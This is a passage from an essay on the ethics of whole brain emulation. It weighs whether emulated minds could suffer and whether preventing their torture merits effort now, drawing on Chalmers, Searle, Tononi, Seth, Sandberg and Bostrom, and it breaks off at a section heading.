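# Whether Preventing the Torture of Emulated Minds Is Worth Significant Effort

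## What the question asks and what an answer needs

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a brain as software. Researchers would map a particular brain in enough detail for a computer to reproduce its internal workings as well as its outward behaviour. Nobody has done this for a human. If someone does, and if running the program creates a mind, that mind will be a file that the computer's owner could copy, and the owner could torture the copies in private for little more than the price of the electricity. The question is how much money and work we should put into preventing this today, while a great deal of suffering that certainly exists goes unrelieved. The answer depends on ethical judgments and on many facts.

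In June 2011 a small online discussion took up this question. The person who started the discussion doubted that anyone could prevent the torture of emulated minds, since plenty of people already enjoy tormenting the characters in The Sims, a video game about running a household. A reader then asked how much effort prevention would be worth. Someone replied that this depends partly on one's preferences and partly on facts, such as whether emulations are conscious, what prevention would require and what better things the same effort could do. This person badly wanted torture not to happen, and predicted that if preventing it deserved little effort, that would be because other evils are easier to prevent. The reader was more pessimistic, and thought that caring about emulations would probably achieve little for the effort and that defining their torture, let alone preventing it, might be impossible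 in practice. The reader also thought that people's preference against such torture would probably not look strong once they had to say what they would give up for it.

Low returns and the lack of a definition are separate complaints, since a cause can be clearly defined and still be a poor use of money. The pessimist's best point was that there may be no way to find out whether a given program tortures someone without running it, and running it would inflict the torture. This is a real obstacle for arbitrary code, but a smaller one for an emulation of a human brain, because people already know a good deal about what hurts human beings, and a faithful copy would presumably react to the same things.

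### What an emulation is

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into three steps. First, researchers record activity in the living brain, using either electrodes or microscopes and fluorescent indicators. They also switch chosen neurons on and off to see how the rest of the network responds. Second, they map the brain's structure, which destroys the brain. After death they fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices that are often only tens of nanometres thick, and image the slices. Software then traces the neurons, and people correct its errors. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which others. Third, they build and run a model in which equations represent the neurons and synapses, and they tune the equations until the model reproduces the activity recorded in the living brain. They can also give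 the model a simulated or robotic body, so that it receives sensory signals and produces movements.

Some of this engineering matters to the ethics. If mapping a brain kills the person, or can only be done after death, no living original remains to speak up for the copy. Whoever runs the model also decides what reaches its senses.

An emulation differs from a simulation, though many people use the words interchangeably. Zanichelli and colleagues take their distinction from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the processes that produced them. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary, which can imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. But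 a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely produce a plausible but invented answer, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none.

Suppose the diary model and the emulation both print a plea for the pain to stop. The diary model might print it because people in pain write such things. The emulation would print it because processes like those that make a human beg are running inside it. The plea is therefore better evidence of pain in the emulation than in the diary model, though it doesn't prove that the emulation feels anything or that the diary model feels nothing.

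If builders removed the capacity to suffer, the result might be better, but it would not be an emulation. They would also first have to know which parts to remove. A commenter on the economics site Econlib (2016) recalled a similar argument with Robin Hanson, the economist who wrote *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulations. The commenter saw no sense in building a computer that copied human prejudice, greed and laziness, but Hanson insisted that without them it would not be an emulation.

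In their survey, Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as whole-brain if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the original. They also define a "minimal brain emulation" by listing the properties a model needs to count as an emulation at all, and they grade models on seven dimensions, including the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types and how far connections can change with experience. A model can meet the minimum and still predict its biological original badly, because fidelity is measured separately. These are engineering conventions, and the survey explicitly excludes consciousness and ethics. Nothing suggests that suffering begins at 90% of neurons. A model might need more or less detail to suffer than to pass for the person it copies.

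### Conscious, moral patient, torture

A being is conscious if it has subjective experience. An emulation that isn't conscious cannot be a victim, whatever it outputs. Another commenter on Econlib, Jan Mikkelsen, argued from economics that emulations that were not conscious would lack the value people ascribe to them, so anyone who grants them that value may reasonably think of them as conscious. The inference is weak, because an employer pays for what a worker gets done, and people disagree about whether getting things done requires experience. What matters for torture is the capacity to suffer, and consciousness is not quite enough for that. One can at least conceive of a mind that sees colours and hears sounds but isn't bothered by any of it.

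A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. Unlike a painting, a dog is a moral patient, because torturing it wrongs the dog itself and not just its owner. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) distinguish the moral status of thinking machines from the problem of stopping them from harming humans and other morally relevant beings. People who worry about the torture of emulations are concerned with the machines' own moral status.

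Torture is the deliberate infliction of severe suffering on a being that cannot escape it. This definition does not require bodily injury, because an emulation has no flesh and an operator could restore it from a saved file afterwards with no lasting trace. Requiring injury would make torturing an emulation impossible by definition. Writers on the torture of human beings have dropped the requirement for their own reasons. *Torture Lite* (2009), a reply in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs* to an essay by Jessica Wolfendale, credits her with demolishing the distinction between "full-blown" torture and supposedly milder methods such as sleep deprivation and stress positions, at least when that distinction is based on severity of pain or permanence of injury.

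The word "deliberate" excludes suffering that comes from neglect or error. An early emulation might be in agony because its makers got the chemistry wrong, and there could be more of this accidental agony than torture in total. It would be just as bad for the emulation, but it needs different remedies, such as testing standards instead of criminal law. The condition about escape excludes ordeals that people choose, such as a gruelling virtual world that they enter willingly and can leave at will. Hard cases remain, especially where the operator could have altered the mind until it consented. But the pessimist of 2011 claimed too much on this point, because human torture has hard cases too, and nobody concludes from them that the central cases lack a definition.

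### Wrong, as bad as a human's, and worth preventing now

People discussing emulated minds tend to conflate three claims: that torturing an emulation would be wrong, that it would be as bad as torturing a human being, and that preventing it deserves resources now.

The claim that torturing an emulated mind would be wrong needs the least support. It requires only that the emulation can suffer and that its suffering matters morally. Many people would call the act wrong even if there were only a chance that the emulation could suffer, since the torturer gives up so little by abstaining.

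The best-known argument for equal badness comes from Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. They argue that there could be artificial beings that differ from humans in no morally relevant respect, and that such beings would deserve similar moral consideration. People would owe these beings no less for having made them, and probably more. The argument is conditional, so it leaves open whether any particular emulation would be such a being.

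Neither claim entails that anyone should spend money on prevention now. If a prisoner is being tortured in a place that nobody can reach or influence, the torture is wrong and as bad as torture gets, but a donation towards stopping it would achieve nothing. Conversely, preventing torture that matters less can be a better use of money. Suppose that an hour of an emulation's torture counted for only a tenth of a human hour, but that a dollar could avert a hundred emulation hours for every human hour. The dollar would then do ten times as much good if spent on emulations.

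The practical claim needs a reason to think that effort spent now would accomplish something, and preferably more than the same effort later. *Digital minds must be protected from torture*, a post on a forum of the effective altruism movement (people who try to find where money and work do the most good), argues against leaving enforcement to the smarter intelligences of the future. By then, society might have locked itself into an arrangement under which a good plan comes too late, and a clear target worked out beforehand might prevent that. The post states this as a worry, without giving a mechanism. Another worry is that rules drafted decades early will fit the wrong machines. Still, an argument of roughly this kind has to succeed if money should go to the problem before the technology exists.

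### The quantity to estimate

All this fits into one expression:

hours of torture averted per dollar = P(built) × P(can suffer | built) × expected subjective hours of torture × fraction averted ÷ cost

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". Multiplying the result by a moral weight per hour gives a figure to compare with those for other causes. The relevant kinds of evidence differ considerably from factor to factor.

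| Factor | What it stands for | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| P(built) | The chance that someone builds a working emulation of a human brain | Laboratory results; surveys of experts |
| P(can suffer \| built) | The chance that such an emulation has a mind that can suffer | Philosophical argument; thought experiments; surveys, as a record of opinion |
| Expected subjective hours | Hours of torture, as the victims live through them, if nobody makes the extra effort | How people treat victims in their power today; thought experiments on how to count copies and fast-running minds |
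| Fraction averted | The share of those hours that the effort prevents | Tests of technical safeguards; the record of comparable laws |
| Cost | What the effort takes, in dollars | Budgets of similar work |
| Moral weight | How bad one such hour is, if an hour of human torture counts as 1 | Studies of what people value; moral theory |

Evidence for one factor does not carry over to another. If a laboratory produced an emulation that screamed exactly when its original would have, P(built) would be 1. But someone who believes that only living tissue can feel would have no reason to change their mind about the next line of the table, whether the emulation can feel.

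The weight measures how bad an hour is if there is a victim, while doubt about whether there is one belongs in the probability. A person who gives emulations a 10% chance of being able to suffer, and then counts each hour at a tenth because the emulation may not really feel it, has counted the same doubt twice. The weight can also exceed 1. The forum post argues that people could optimise digital minds to suffer far more intensely than any biological organism can. An unaltered emulation should have roughly the human range of suffering, but its owner might alter it.

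Multiplying the average number of hours of torture by the average fraction averted can also mislead. Take two equally likely futures, with invented numbers. In one, governments police the hardware, there are 10 million hours of torture, and a campaign averts 80% of them. In the other, anyone can run anything at home, there are 990 million hours, and the same campaign averts 2%. The averages are 500 million hours and 41%, and multiplying them gives 205 million hours averted. The true expectation is 13.9 million, about a fifteenth of that. A similar pattern is quite likely in reality, because whatever makes torture common will often make it hard to stop.

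The expression counts total hours of torture because other people's happiness does not lessen a victim's suffering, and because a prevention budget would be spent on reducing those hours. Some people would object that any growing civilisation will probably contain more torture in absolute terms, and that perhaps we should worry instead about torture's share of all experience, which could stay tiny because there is seldom much to gain from torturing people.

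### Three sizes of effort

"Significant effort" is vague enough that people could agree or disagree about it only because they read the phrase differently. It could mean five or ten researchers with a total budget of one or two million dollars a year. It could mean a funded field, with a few hundred specialists and tens of millions of dollars a year. Or it could mean a leading global priority, on which governments spend billions and sign treaties, as they do for nuclear weapons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if neighbouring areas of neuroscience, hardware and software are included. A funded field would therefore have about as many people working to prevent the torture of emulations as now work directly on creating them.

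A few researchers would mostly produce better estimates, and the case for them does not require that they avert any torture themselves. The forum post lists questions they could start on, such as how much computing hardware private owners will have, how many digital minds it could run, and whether anyone could police its use without wrecking privacy or concentrating power. The case for a funded field is harder to make, because it requires reasons to think that early work changes the outcome. For a leading global priority, the weighted hours per dollar would have to compare well with those of the best rival causes, and still do so after the first few hundred million dollars had paid for all the available research.

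## Philosophical arguments about whether an emulation could suffer

If emulations cannot suffer, nobody can torture one, and the rest of the estimate comes to nothing. No experiment has settled whether they can. What we have instead is decades of argument about what it is in a brain that makes suffering possible. The case for thinking that an emulation could suffer runs as follows:

1. (Dependence) Whether a brain suffers, and how badly, depends on its causal organisation at some level of detail.
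2. (Reproduction) An emulation reproduces that organisation at that level.
3. (Victims) Human brains can suffer.
4. So an emulation of a human brain can suffer.

Dependence applies functionalism to suffering. Functionalism is the view that having a mind depends on how a system's states are causally organised, not on what the system is made of. Reproduction isn't true by definition, because builders could choose the wrong level of detail at which to copy a brain. Nobody in this debate disputes Victims. Someone who gives Dependence a 60% chance, and Reproduction a 70% chance if Dependence holds, should therefore give the conclusion at least a 42% chance. The figure could be higher, since an emulation might suffer for some reason this argument leaves out.

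### Fading qualia

The best-known defence of Dependence is David Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the painfulness of a headache. Chalmers describes a system's functional organisation by listing its components, the states each component can be in, and the rules by which each one's next state depends on the others and on outside inputs. He calls two systems functional isomorphs if they share this organisation in enough detail to fix everything they would do. His principle of organisational invariance holds that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has exactly the same experiences. He means this as a claim about the laws of nature in our world, and he grants that an isomorph that feels nothing is conceivable.

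To defend the principle, he supposes that it is false. In his thought experiment, a man at a basketball game has a throbbing headache, while Robot, a silicon isomorph of him, feels nothing. Surgeons replace one of the man's neurons with a chip that takes in the same electrical and chemical signals and sends out the same responses. They then replace the neuron next to it, and the two chips can communicate digitally. They continue until every neuron is gone and the man's brain is a copy of Robot's. His behaviour never changes, because each chip does the job of the neuron it replaced. But the headache is gone by the end, so along the way it either vanishes suddenly or fades.

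If the headache vanishes suddenly, then swapping a single neuron, or even a few molecules inside one, turns a whole field of experience on or off. Chalmers points out that no fundamental law we know of has jumps like this. If the headache fades gradually, then someone halfway through the process, whom he calls Joe, feels only the mildest twinge. Joe still complains of a throbbing headache and even believes he has one, in so far as believing is a matter of how his brain works. He is sane and attentive, and he reasons as well as the original man did, yet he is completely wrong about what he feels. Chalmers finds it much easier to believe that the headache never faded, in which case Robot has it too.

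The argument assumes that conscious, rational beings are generally right about their own experience. There are exceptions, such as blind people who insist they can see, but Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. The philosopher Ned Block thinks this begs the question. If Joe's introspection is wrong about everything, that looks like a malfunction, and his normal functional organisation doesn't rule it out.

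Searle, an opponent of functionalism, imagined the operation differently. The patient notices that he is going blind and tries to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly describing a red object. If this could happen, an emulation might be in agony while behaving as if nothing were wrong. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could account for his horror. The remaining neurons do exactly what they did before, and Searle would hardly attribute the horror to the chips. This reply seems right, at least if a new belief, such as the patient's belief that he is going blind, requires some change in what the brain does.

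Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, gives a better reply. Suppose that an experience is a certain brain-wide pattern of brain activity, much as water is H2O. As the chips go in, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes unclear whether it still counts as *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace tiny pieces of the bronze with gold. At some point there is no definite answer to whether the statue is a bronze of Aristotle, but it is never a bronze of somebody else. Likewise, halfway through the operation there is no definite answer to whether Joe has the throbbing headache, but he never definitely has a mere twinge. Nobody is ever definitely conscious and wrong about what they are experiencing, so the absurdity Chalmers relies on doesn't arise, and Robot can still be unconscious.

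This escape requires two assumptions that Mogensen considers plausible but controversial. The first is that consciousness has borderline cases, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. Mogensen answers that life evolved gradually from single cells, so a sharp line between conscious and unconscious creatures would be stranger. The second is holism, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only as parts of the whole. Without holism, the surgeons could start with the neurons that carry pain and produce a man who definitely sees the game and definitely feels no pain, but insists that he has a splitting headache. Mogensen doesn't try to show that Robot feels nothing. If he is right, people whose confidence that emulations would suffer rests on the fading argument should be less confident, but they have no new reason to think that emulations wouldn't suffer.

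### Dancing qualia

A copy might also feel something different from what the original felt. Chalmers addresses this with another thought experiment. Suppose a silicon isomorph sees blue where its original sees red, and imagine a series of intermediate brains that are 10% silicon, 20% silicon and so on. Red can't turn into blue in ten unnoticeable jumps, so some neighbouring pair must have noticeably different experiences, although only a tenth of their brains differs. Then suppose we build the silicon version of that tenth and install it in the first brain of the pair, beside the living circuit that does the same job, with a switch to choose between them.

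Chalmers imagines a switch that makes a person's brain match their neighbour's, which functions the same way but produces an experience of blue where the person's own brain produces red. Flipping the switch should make an apple on the desk look blue instead of red, and flipping it back should make it look red again. But the person would notice nothing, even while staring at the apple, because their brain functions exactly as it would have if nobody had touched the switch. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that an experience could change so much without an attentive, rational person noticing. The same argument works against the idea that silicon feels nothing. The case is even stranger with pain, since someone could alternate between agony and comfort without noticing.

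Chalmers limits the swap to a tenth of the brain because, if half changed at once, someone could say that the switch had created a new person, who would have nothing to compare. He also admits some loopholes. For example, a circuit from a much faster brain wouldn't fit into a slower one, so the argument doesn't rule out that speed alone changes experience. He thinks it would be arbitrary if speed did this when nothing else could, but an emulation might well run at a different speed from a brain.

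In *Let's Dance!*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima accuse the argument of equivocation. There is certainly a difficulty about noticing, because to notice a change, a person must compare how things look now with a memory of how they looked before. If the switch also changes how the memory feels, the two will match. Chalmers once thought this argument was stronger than the fading argument, but according to Mogensen he now prefers the latter.

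Performing the operation wouldn't help much. Chalmers says we already know that the subject would report a constant red, but everyone in the dispute predicts that report, including those who think the qualia would switch back and forth. Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* imagines an unconscious patient whose neurons are replaced and who couldn't tell on waking which kind they had. It concludes that it would "feel" the same on the inside, but the set-up only guarantees that the patient couldn't tell the difference, which doesn't establish that it would feel the same.

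Robot also differs from a real emulation. It has a chip for every neuron, whereas an emulation would probably run on a general-purpose computer whose processors simulate the neurons in turn. Chalmers tries to extend his argument to this case by imagining the neurons replaced with tiny people, who gradually take over one another's tasks and keep written records until one person does all the work with pen and paper. He says that if the causal organisation survives among the marks on the paper, so does the experience, though the person doing the work doesn't have it. Many people who would accept that a brain made of chips can feel pain will reject this conclusion.

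### Storms, hardware and life

John Searle made the most popular objection to the idea that an emulation could suffer in 1980. He argued that a computer simulation of a mind wouldn't have a mind, just as a simulation of a rainstorm wouldn't leave us drenched. On his view, brains cause consciousness in the way that stomachs cause digestion. He thought a machine could also be conscious, but that it would need the same causal powers as a brain, and that running a program doesn't provide them.

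The usual reply is that a simulation can really do some of the things it simulates, as a simulated pocket calculator really adds. A simulated storm isn't wet because wetness takes water. The two sides disagree about whether suffering is more like wetness or addition, so the storm illustrates Searle's position but gives little reason to hold it. A running emulation is also more than a description, because voltages in the computer cause other voltages in a pattern that corresponds to the firing of the neurons. However, that correspondence may hold only between neurons and numbers in memory, while the computer's physical wiring looks nothing like a brain.

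Integrated information theory, devised by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, implies that that wiring determines whether an emulation is conscious. Roughly, a physical system's present state constrains its own past and future, and some of this constraint is lost if the system is cut in two. The amount lost at the least damaging cut is the system's integrated information, written Φ (phi), and the higher the Φ, the more conscious the system. Φ is calculated from physical parts, such as transistors, and not from the variables in a program. In a conventional computer, each transistor directly affects only a few others, and the theory treats the machine as many small systems with very little Φ each, whatever program it runs. According to the theory, a perfect emulation on such a machine would plead for mercy but have almost no consciousness, while the same emulation could be fully conscious on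 a chip with physical connections like those of a brain.

The fading argument can also be used against this theory. If a chip replaced each neuron in a brain, the theory may well count the result as conscious. If the chips' work were then moved into a shared processor a few at a time, the subject's reports would never change, yet the theory implies that almost no consciousness would remain by the end. Its defenders therefore have to accept, and mostly do, that consciousness can fade away while a person goes on sincerely describing it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also objected that, by the theory's own mathematics, a large and simple grid of logic gates that does nothing interesting could be more conscious than a human being. Tononi accepted this consequence too, but people who find it absurd consider the theory refuted. Anyone who gives the theory, say, a 10% chance of being true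 should slightly lower their credence that emulations on ordinary computers are conscious, though a switch to brain-like hardware would remove that reassurance.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, thinks an emulation would not be conscious because it would not be alive. His view is a form of biological naturalism, on which consciousness is a property of living things. Brains, he argues, constantly predict the signals they receive, and the most basic predictions concern the state of the body, such as its heartbeat, temperature and blood chemistry. These predictions help keep the body alive, and emotions and moods are what this regulation feels like. Every neuron also has to keep itself going by burning fuel and rebuilding its own parts. A computer program does not have to maintain itself in this way, and one can stop it, copy it and move it to another machine because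 what it does is separable from what it runs on.

If Seth is right, suffering is the experience we should least expect in an emulation, because suffering is so plausibly about how things are going for a body. One could give the emulation a simulated body with a simulated metabolism, but he can answer that a simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive, just as Searle's simulated storm makes nothing wet. The evidence for Seth's view is weak. Every being we know to be conscious is alive, but every one of them also evolved and has a nervous system, so we can't tell from these examples which of those features matters. Seth considers machine consciousness unlikely on the present path but more plausible as machines become more like brains, and an emulation would be more like a brain than any other program.

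Someone who thinks experience requires living tissue could also argue that no chip could do a neuron's job, because the job involves the neuron's whole metabolism. As Mogensen notes, this is compatible with Chalmers's principle, which implies only that isomorphs without living tissue would have the same experiences *if* they existed. If no chip could do the job, Dependence could still be true, but Reproduction would be false.

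### Detail below the neuron

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum attacks Reproduction more directly. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) argues that a connectome is not enough to copy a brain. Emulation attracts many enthusiasts because it seems to let one copy a brain without understanding it, but he replies that one must still know which details to copy. A connectome leaves out serotonin, dopamine, histamine and many other chemicals that modulate how neurons behave. These can change a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence a whole circuit. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, they act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs can calm people, excite them or make them hallucinate, probably without altering the connectome.

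Mandelbaum concludes that functionalists must either give up functionalism about consciousness and accept a biological theory, or hold that the organisation that matters lies below the level of the neuron, perhaps in its biochemistry. In the second case, emulation needs far more data than its supporters hoped. If emulation required a molecule-for-molecule copy, he thinks it would be out of reach even in the medium to long term.

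This is a strong case against an emulation built from a wiring diagram alone. But Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap calls for a model with all the *relevant* properties of a brain, and such a model could include serotonin concentration as another variable. Including it would make emulation harder, which lowers P(built), but it need not lower P(can suffer | built). That probability falls only if builders leave out the chemistry and still get something that passes for the original. Chalmers's standard would mostly rule this out, because he requires enough detail to determine everything the system would do, so the copy would have to include any chemical that changes how someone behaves.

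Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is one of very few live theories of consciousness, not that it is true. One argument for it, from Block, starts with an experiment in which subjects briefly see twelve letters in three rows of four. If a cue afterwards picks out a row, they can report three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can report only three or four letters in total. Block infers that they consciously saw all twelve but had access to only a few, so consciousness can't consist in being available for report. Other philosophers read the results differently. Even if Block is right, it doesn't follow that consciousness requires living cells, because the unreported experience could depend on the organisation of a smaller part of the brain. But it would follow that a mind, emulated or not, could suffer more than it can report.

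### Pain without a body

Most of this debate is about colours, but pain raises its own questions, such as whether an emulation needs a body to feel it. If an emulation can feel anything, it probably doesn't need one. Many amputees feel pain in a missing limb, so pain doesn't require the body part that seems to hurt. Mandelbaum, a critic of emulation, considers the body a small obstacle, since anyone who could copy a whole brain could also supply substitutes for its senses and movements. An emulation with no body at all might be worse off than one with a simulated body. Nobody knows what a human brain does when every signal from the body stops at once, but phantom limb pain suggests that the loss might hurt.

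Chemistry matters more than wiring. Morphine relieves pain without rewiring the brain. A few people feel no pain from birth because a mutation disables a single type of sodium channel in their nerves, and no wiring diagram would show this. Some patients with brain damage can recognise a pain and describe it accurately but don't mind it. So the sensation of pain can occur without suffering, and a crude emulation might reproduce one without the other.

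Leaving out parts of the brain or body could make an emulation suffer more. The brain produces its own opioids, which dampen pain, so an emulation without them could feel more pain than its original did. The body also limits torture, because victims faint, go into shock or die. An emulation need not do any of these unless someone has modelled them. The philosopher Chomanski notes that the vulnerability of emulations has received less attention than other ethical problems they raise.

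Mandelbaum doubts that builders could leave out feeling altogether and still have a useful emulation. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, and an emulation without desires would have no reason to do anything. It might not even have beliefs, and would amount to a giant calculator that nobody knew how to control. If so, the emulations that people copy and run will tend to have working motivation, and a system that can be motivated is a good candidate for one that can suffer. This is a reason to think a useful emulation is more likely to be able to suffer than a failed attempt picked at random.

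An emulation might feel something quite different from the original in the same circumstances. A commenter in *We are not living in a simulation*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that if his qualia were those of a computer chip, he would feel purple instead of hot, and would be unable to explain why he had gone indoors. However, a functional copy would say that it was too hot outside, and no one could tell from its behaviour that its experience was different. But pain is harder to invert than colour. One can imagine red and blue trading places while everything else stays the same, but it is much less clear how a state could make someone scream, beg and dread its return, and yet feel pleasant.

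### What a scream is worth as evidence

An emulation's plea for mercy is better evidence of pain than a chatbot's, because a chatbot can pick up its pleas from human writing, as the diary example showed. The less the builders tuned the emulation to reproduce human behaviour, the better this evidence is. If they copied neurons and synapses and never trained the emulation to talk about pain, then its talk about pain must come from the mechanisms they copied.

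An emulation's complaints of pain are evidence for Reproduction but not for Dependence. Searle, Tononi and Seth can all agree that a perfect copy would scream, so the screaming gives them no reason to change their minds about Dependence. Suppose someone gives Dependence a 60% chance, and gives even odds that a particular emulation has captured the organisation that matters. Ignoring other routes to suffering, the chance that it can suffer is 30%. The emulation then complains of pain, coherently and just when its original would have. Say this had a 90% chance of happening if the builders captured the right organisation and a 10% chance if they did not. The chance that they captured it rises from 50% to 90%, and the chance that the emulation can suffer rises to 54%. Further complaints could bring the chance that it can suffer close to 60%, but not above it.

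An emulation's silence proves even less than a complaint would, because the emulation might have no way to produce output, or its operator might have blocked it. Checking the model's internal state would be better than waiting for complaints, which is why some proposals for protecting emulations rely on detecting suffering. But anyone making such a check also has to assume that the states that accompany suffering in a brain accompany it in a computer.

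### Acting without an answer

In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, proposed a rule for people who must act before anyone settles whether emulations can suffer. Under this rule, often called the principle of assuming the most, people should assume that an emulation may have every mental property of its original and treat it accordingly, as BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* reports. Sandberg was thinking first of animals, since laboratories might use emulations in place of living ones. If an experiment would be too painful to do on a mouse, researchers shouldn't do it on an emulated mouse either. His reason, according to IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), a summary of a talk he gave, is that we cannot know whether the emulation feels anything, so it is better to be safe than sorry.

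The alternative is to weight by credence, which means multiplying the suffering at stake by the probability that it is real. The two rules often agree that an act is wrong, as with torturing an emulation for fun, even at a credence of 5%.

Assuming that emulations can suffer may lead to a different choice than weighting by credence when helping them means giving up something else of value. Suppose we have a 5% credence that emulations can suffer, and a charity can use its budget to prevent either 1,000 hours of torture among emulations or 200 hours of equally severe torture among human prisoners. If the charity assumes that emulations can suffer, it counts all 1,000 hours and chooses the emulations. If it weights by credence, it counts 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 hours and chooses the prisoners. With weighting, it would choose the emulations only at a credence above 20%.

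One might object that the 50-hour figure is misleading, because the 5% mostly reflects doubt about which theory of consciousness is true, not an estimate that one emulation in twenty suffers. The charity has a 95% chance of helping nobody and a 5% chance of preventing the full 1,000 hours, and repeating the choice with more emulations wouldn't change those odds. People who especially want to avoid the worst outcomes may therefore give the emulations more than 5% of full weight. Others will object to leaving real prisoners in their cells for a 5% chance of helping anyone. A plain expected value calculation adjusts for neither concern, so the gamble counts the same as preventing 50 hours for certain.

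Assuming the most has drawbacks, and Sandberg saw some of them. Suppose an emulation develops an incurable mental illness. If we may not kill a human in that condition, then we may not switch off the emulation either. In a passage that BioEdge quotes, he warns that we could end up with many such "patients", who need significant resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. There might be options that take fewer resources than caring for a human patient. As he told Live Science in *Uploading the Mind*, operators can stop emulations and restore them from backups, so pausing one until a treatment exists may be less bad than killing it. The rule can also underestimate suffering, because under it we assume that an emulation has the mental properties of the original, and an owner may have altered the emulation in a way that lets it suffer more.

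The principle works best as a rule for people who build and run emulations, since they can usually avoid hurting them at modest cost. It works badly as a rule for budgets because it treats an emulation's capacity to suffer as certain, however weak the arguments are, and so diverts money from victims whose suffering nobody doubts. Weighting by credence can still justify spending on emulations. With a credence of 5%, preventing an hour of an emulation's torture does as much expected good per dollar as preventing an equally bad hour of a human being's if it costs one-twentieth as much. With a credence of 50%, it only has to cost half as much.

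## Thought experiments about copies, replays and running speed

Hours of torture are harder to count for an emulation than for a human prisoner, because an emulation's owner can run it on a thousand computers at once, run it a hundred times faster than a brain, record it and play the recording back, or reset it afterwards so that it remembers nothing. Someone who was certain that emulations can suffer, and who knew exactly what every computer had done, might still not know how many hours of torture had taken place. The choice of how to count copies can multiply the expected suffering by a thousand, whereas raising the credence that emulations can suffer from 5% to 50% multiplies it by ten. Any estimate of the value of prevention changes by the same factor as the expected suffering.

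### Duplication and unification

Suppose two brains are in exactly the same physical state, and both are in severe pain. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) calls the view that there are two pains *duplication*, and the view that there is a single pain, produced by both brains, *unification*. How many pains there are is a separate question from how many people there are, since one could hold that two people share one experience, or that one person has the same experience twice.

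Bostrom defends duplication, the view that two brains in identical states have two experiences, by showing what would follow from unification, the view that they have only one. If unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain to the world, so pain would give no one a reason not to do it. Bostrom also finds it farfetched that torturing a person could become less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists somewhere else. If the universe is infinite, as he thinks quite likely, and any given brain state has some probability of arising by chance, then every possible human brain state occurs somewhere whatever we do. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause any pain.

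He also argues that unification would make measurements poor evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation that fills space at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe some unlucky observers will get a reading of 3.1, but we can trust ours because far more observers get the true figure than a false one. On unification, each possible experience of taking a reading occurs exactly once, so false readings are as common as true ones, and our reading is only weak evidence of the real temperature.

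Bruno (2008), a contributor to an internet mailing list, called the ethical version of the infinite-universe argument "wishful thinking". He has a point, because a claim can be true even if it would make morality futile. Duplication doesn't completely avoid this futility either, since adding one pain to infinitely many still leaves infinitely many, but it does imply that the torturer caused a pain that would not otherwise have existed. The argument from evidence is harder to dismiss as wishful thinking, because anyone who decides we can't learn from measurements can't use them as evidence that the universe is infinite.

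On unification, a victim with a distant copy still feels all of the pain, and the copy feels that same pain, much as two printed books can contain one novel. It is therefore also unfair to unification to say that the copy would cancel the victim's suffering. A commenter on Wei Dai's *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, a LessWrong post, took this view and thought that fifty tortured copies of a mind would be no different from one, because the other forty-nine are redundant information.

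In Wei Dai's own example, a hundred identical copies of our world are running on servers whose owners have nearly run out of money. The owners can keep one copy for certain, or take a bet with a 1% chance of keeping all hundred and a 99% chance of losing them all. The expected number of surviving copies is one either way, so anyone who simply adds up copies should be indifferent. Wei Dai would keep the one copy, and guesses that most people would too.

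The example looks different with torture. Suppose a hundred identical copies are about to be tortured for an hour, and a rescuer can either free ninety-nine for certain or take a 99% chance of freeing them all. Under duplication, each option leaves an expected one hour of torture. Under unification, freeing ninety-nine achieves nothing, because the hundredth still has the same experience, so the rescuer should take the gamble, which leaves an expected hundredth of an hour. People who share Wei Dai's preference about survival may find it much harder to say that freeing the ninety-nine was worthless.

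Even if two runs contain two experiences, the second might matter less. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2017), a physicist at Cambridge, asks whether it is better to emulate the life of one woman, Alice, N times or to emulate N different people once each. He uses "replication futility" for the view that repeats of Alice add nothing, and "replication inferiority" for the weaker view that they add less than new people would. Kent is drawn to the weaker view. A universe with a billion identical Alices seems less interesting to him than one with a billion different people, and it seems unfair to give Alice every life and the others none.

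But Kent is writing about good lives, and these reasons don't carry over well to torture. Alice's agony doesn't hurt any less because it would bore an onlooker. If it is unfair to give one person all the benefits, it is also unfair to give one person all the torture, which is a reason to think the repeats are worse. Another point he raises does apply to torture. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, perhaps it makes no difference how many machines do the processing. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) also think consciousness depends on the right computation, but they tentatively hold, without giving an argument, that two runs of a program contain "twice as much" experience as one.

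### One computer or two

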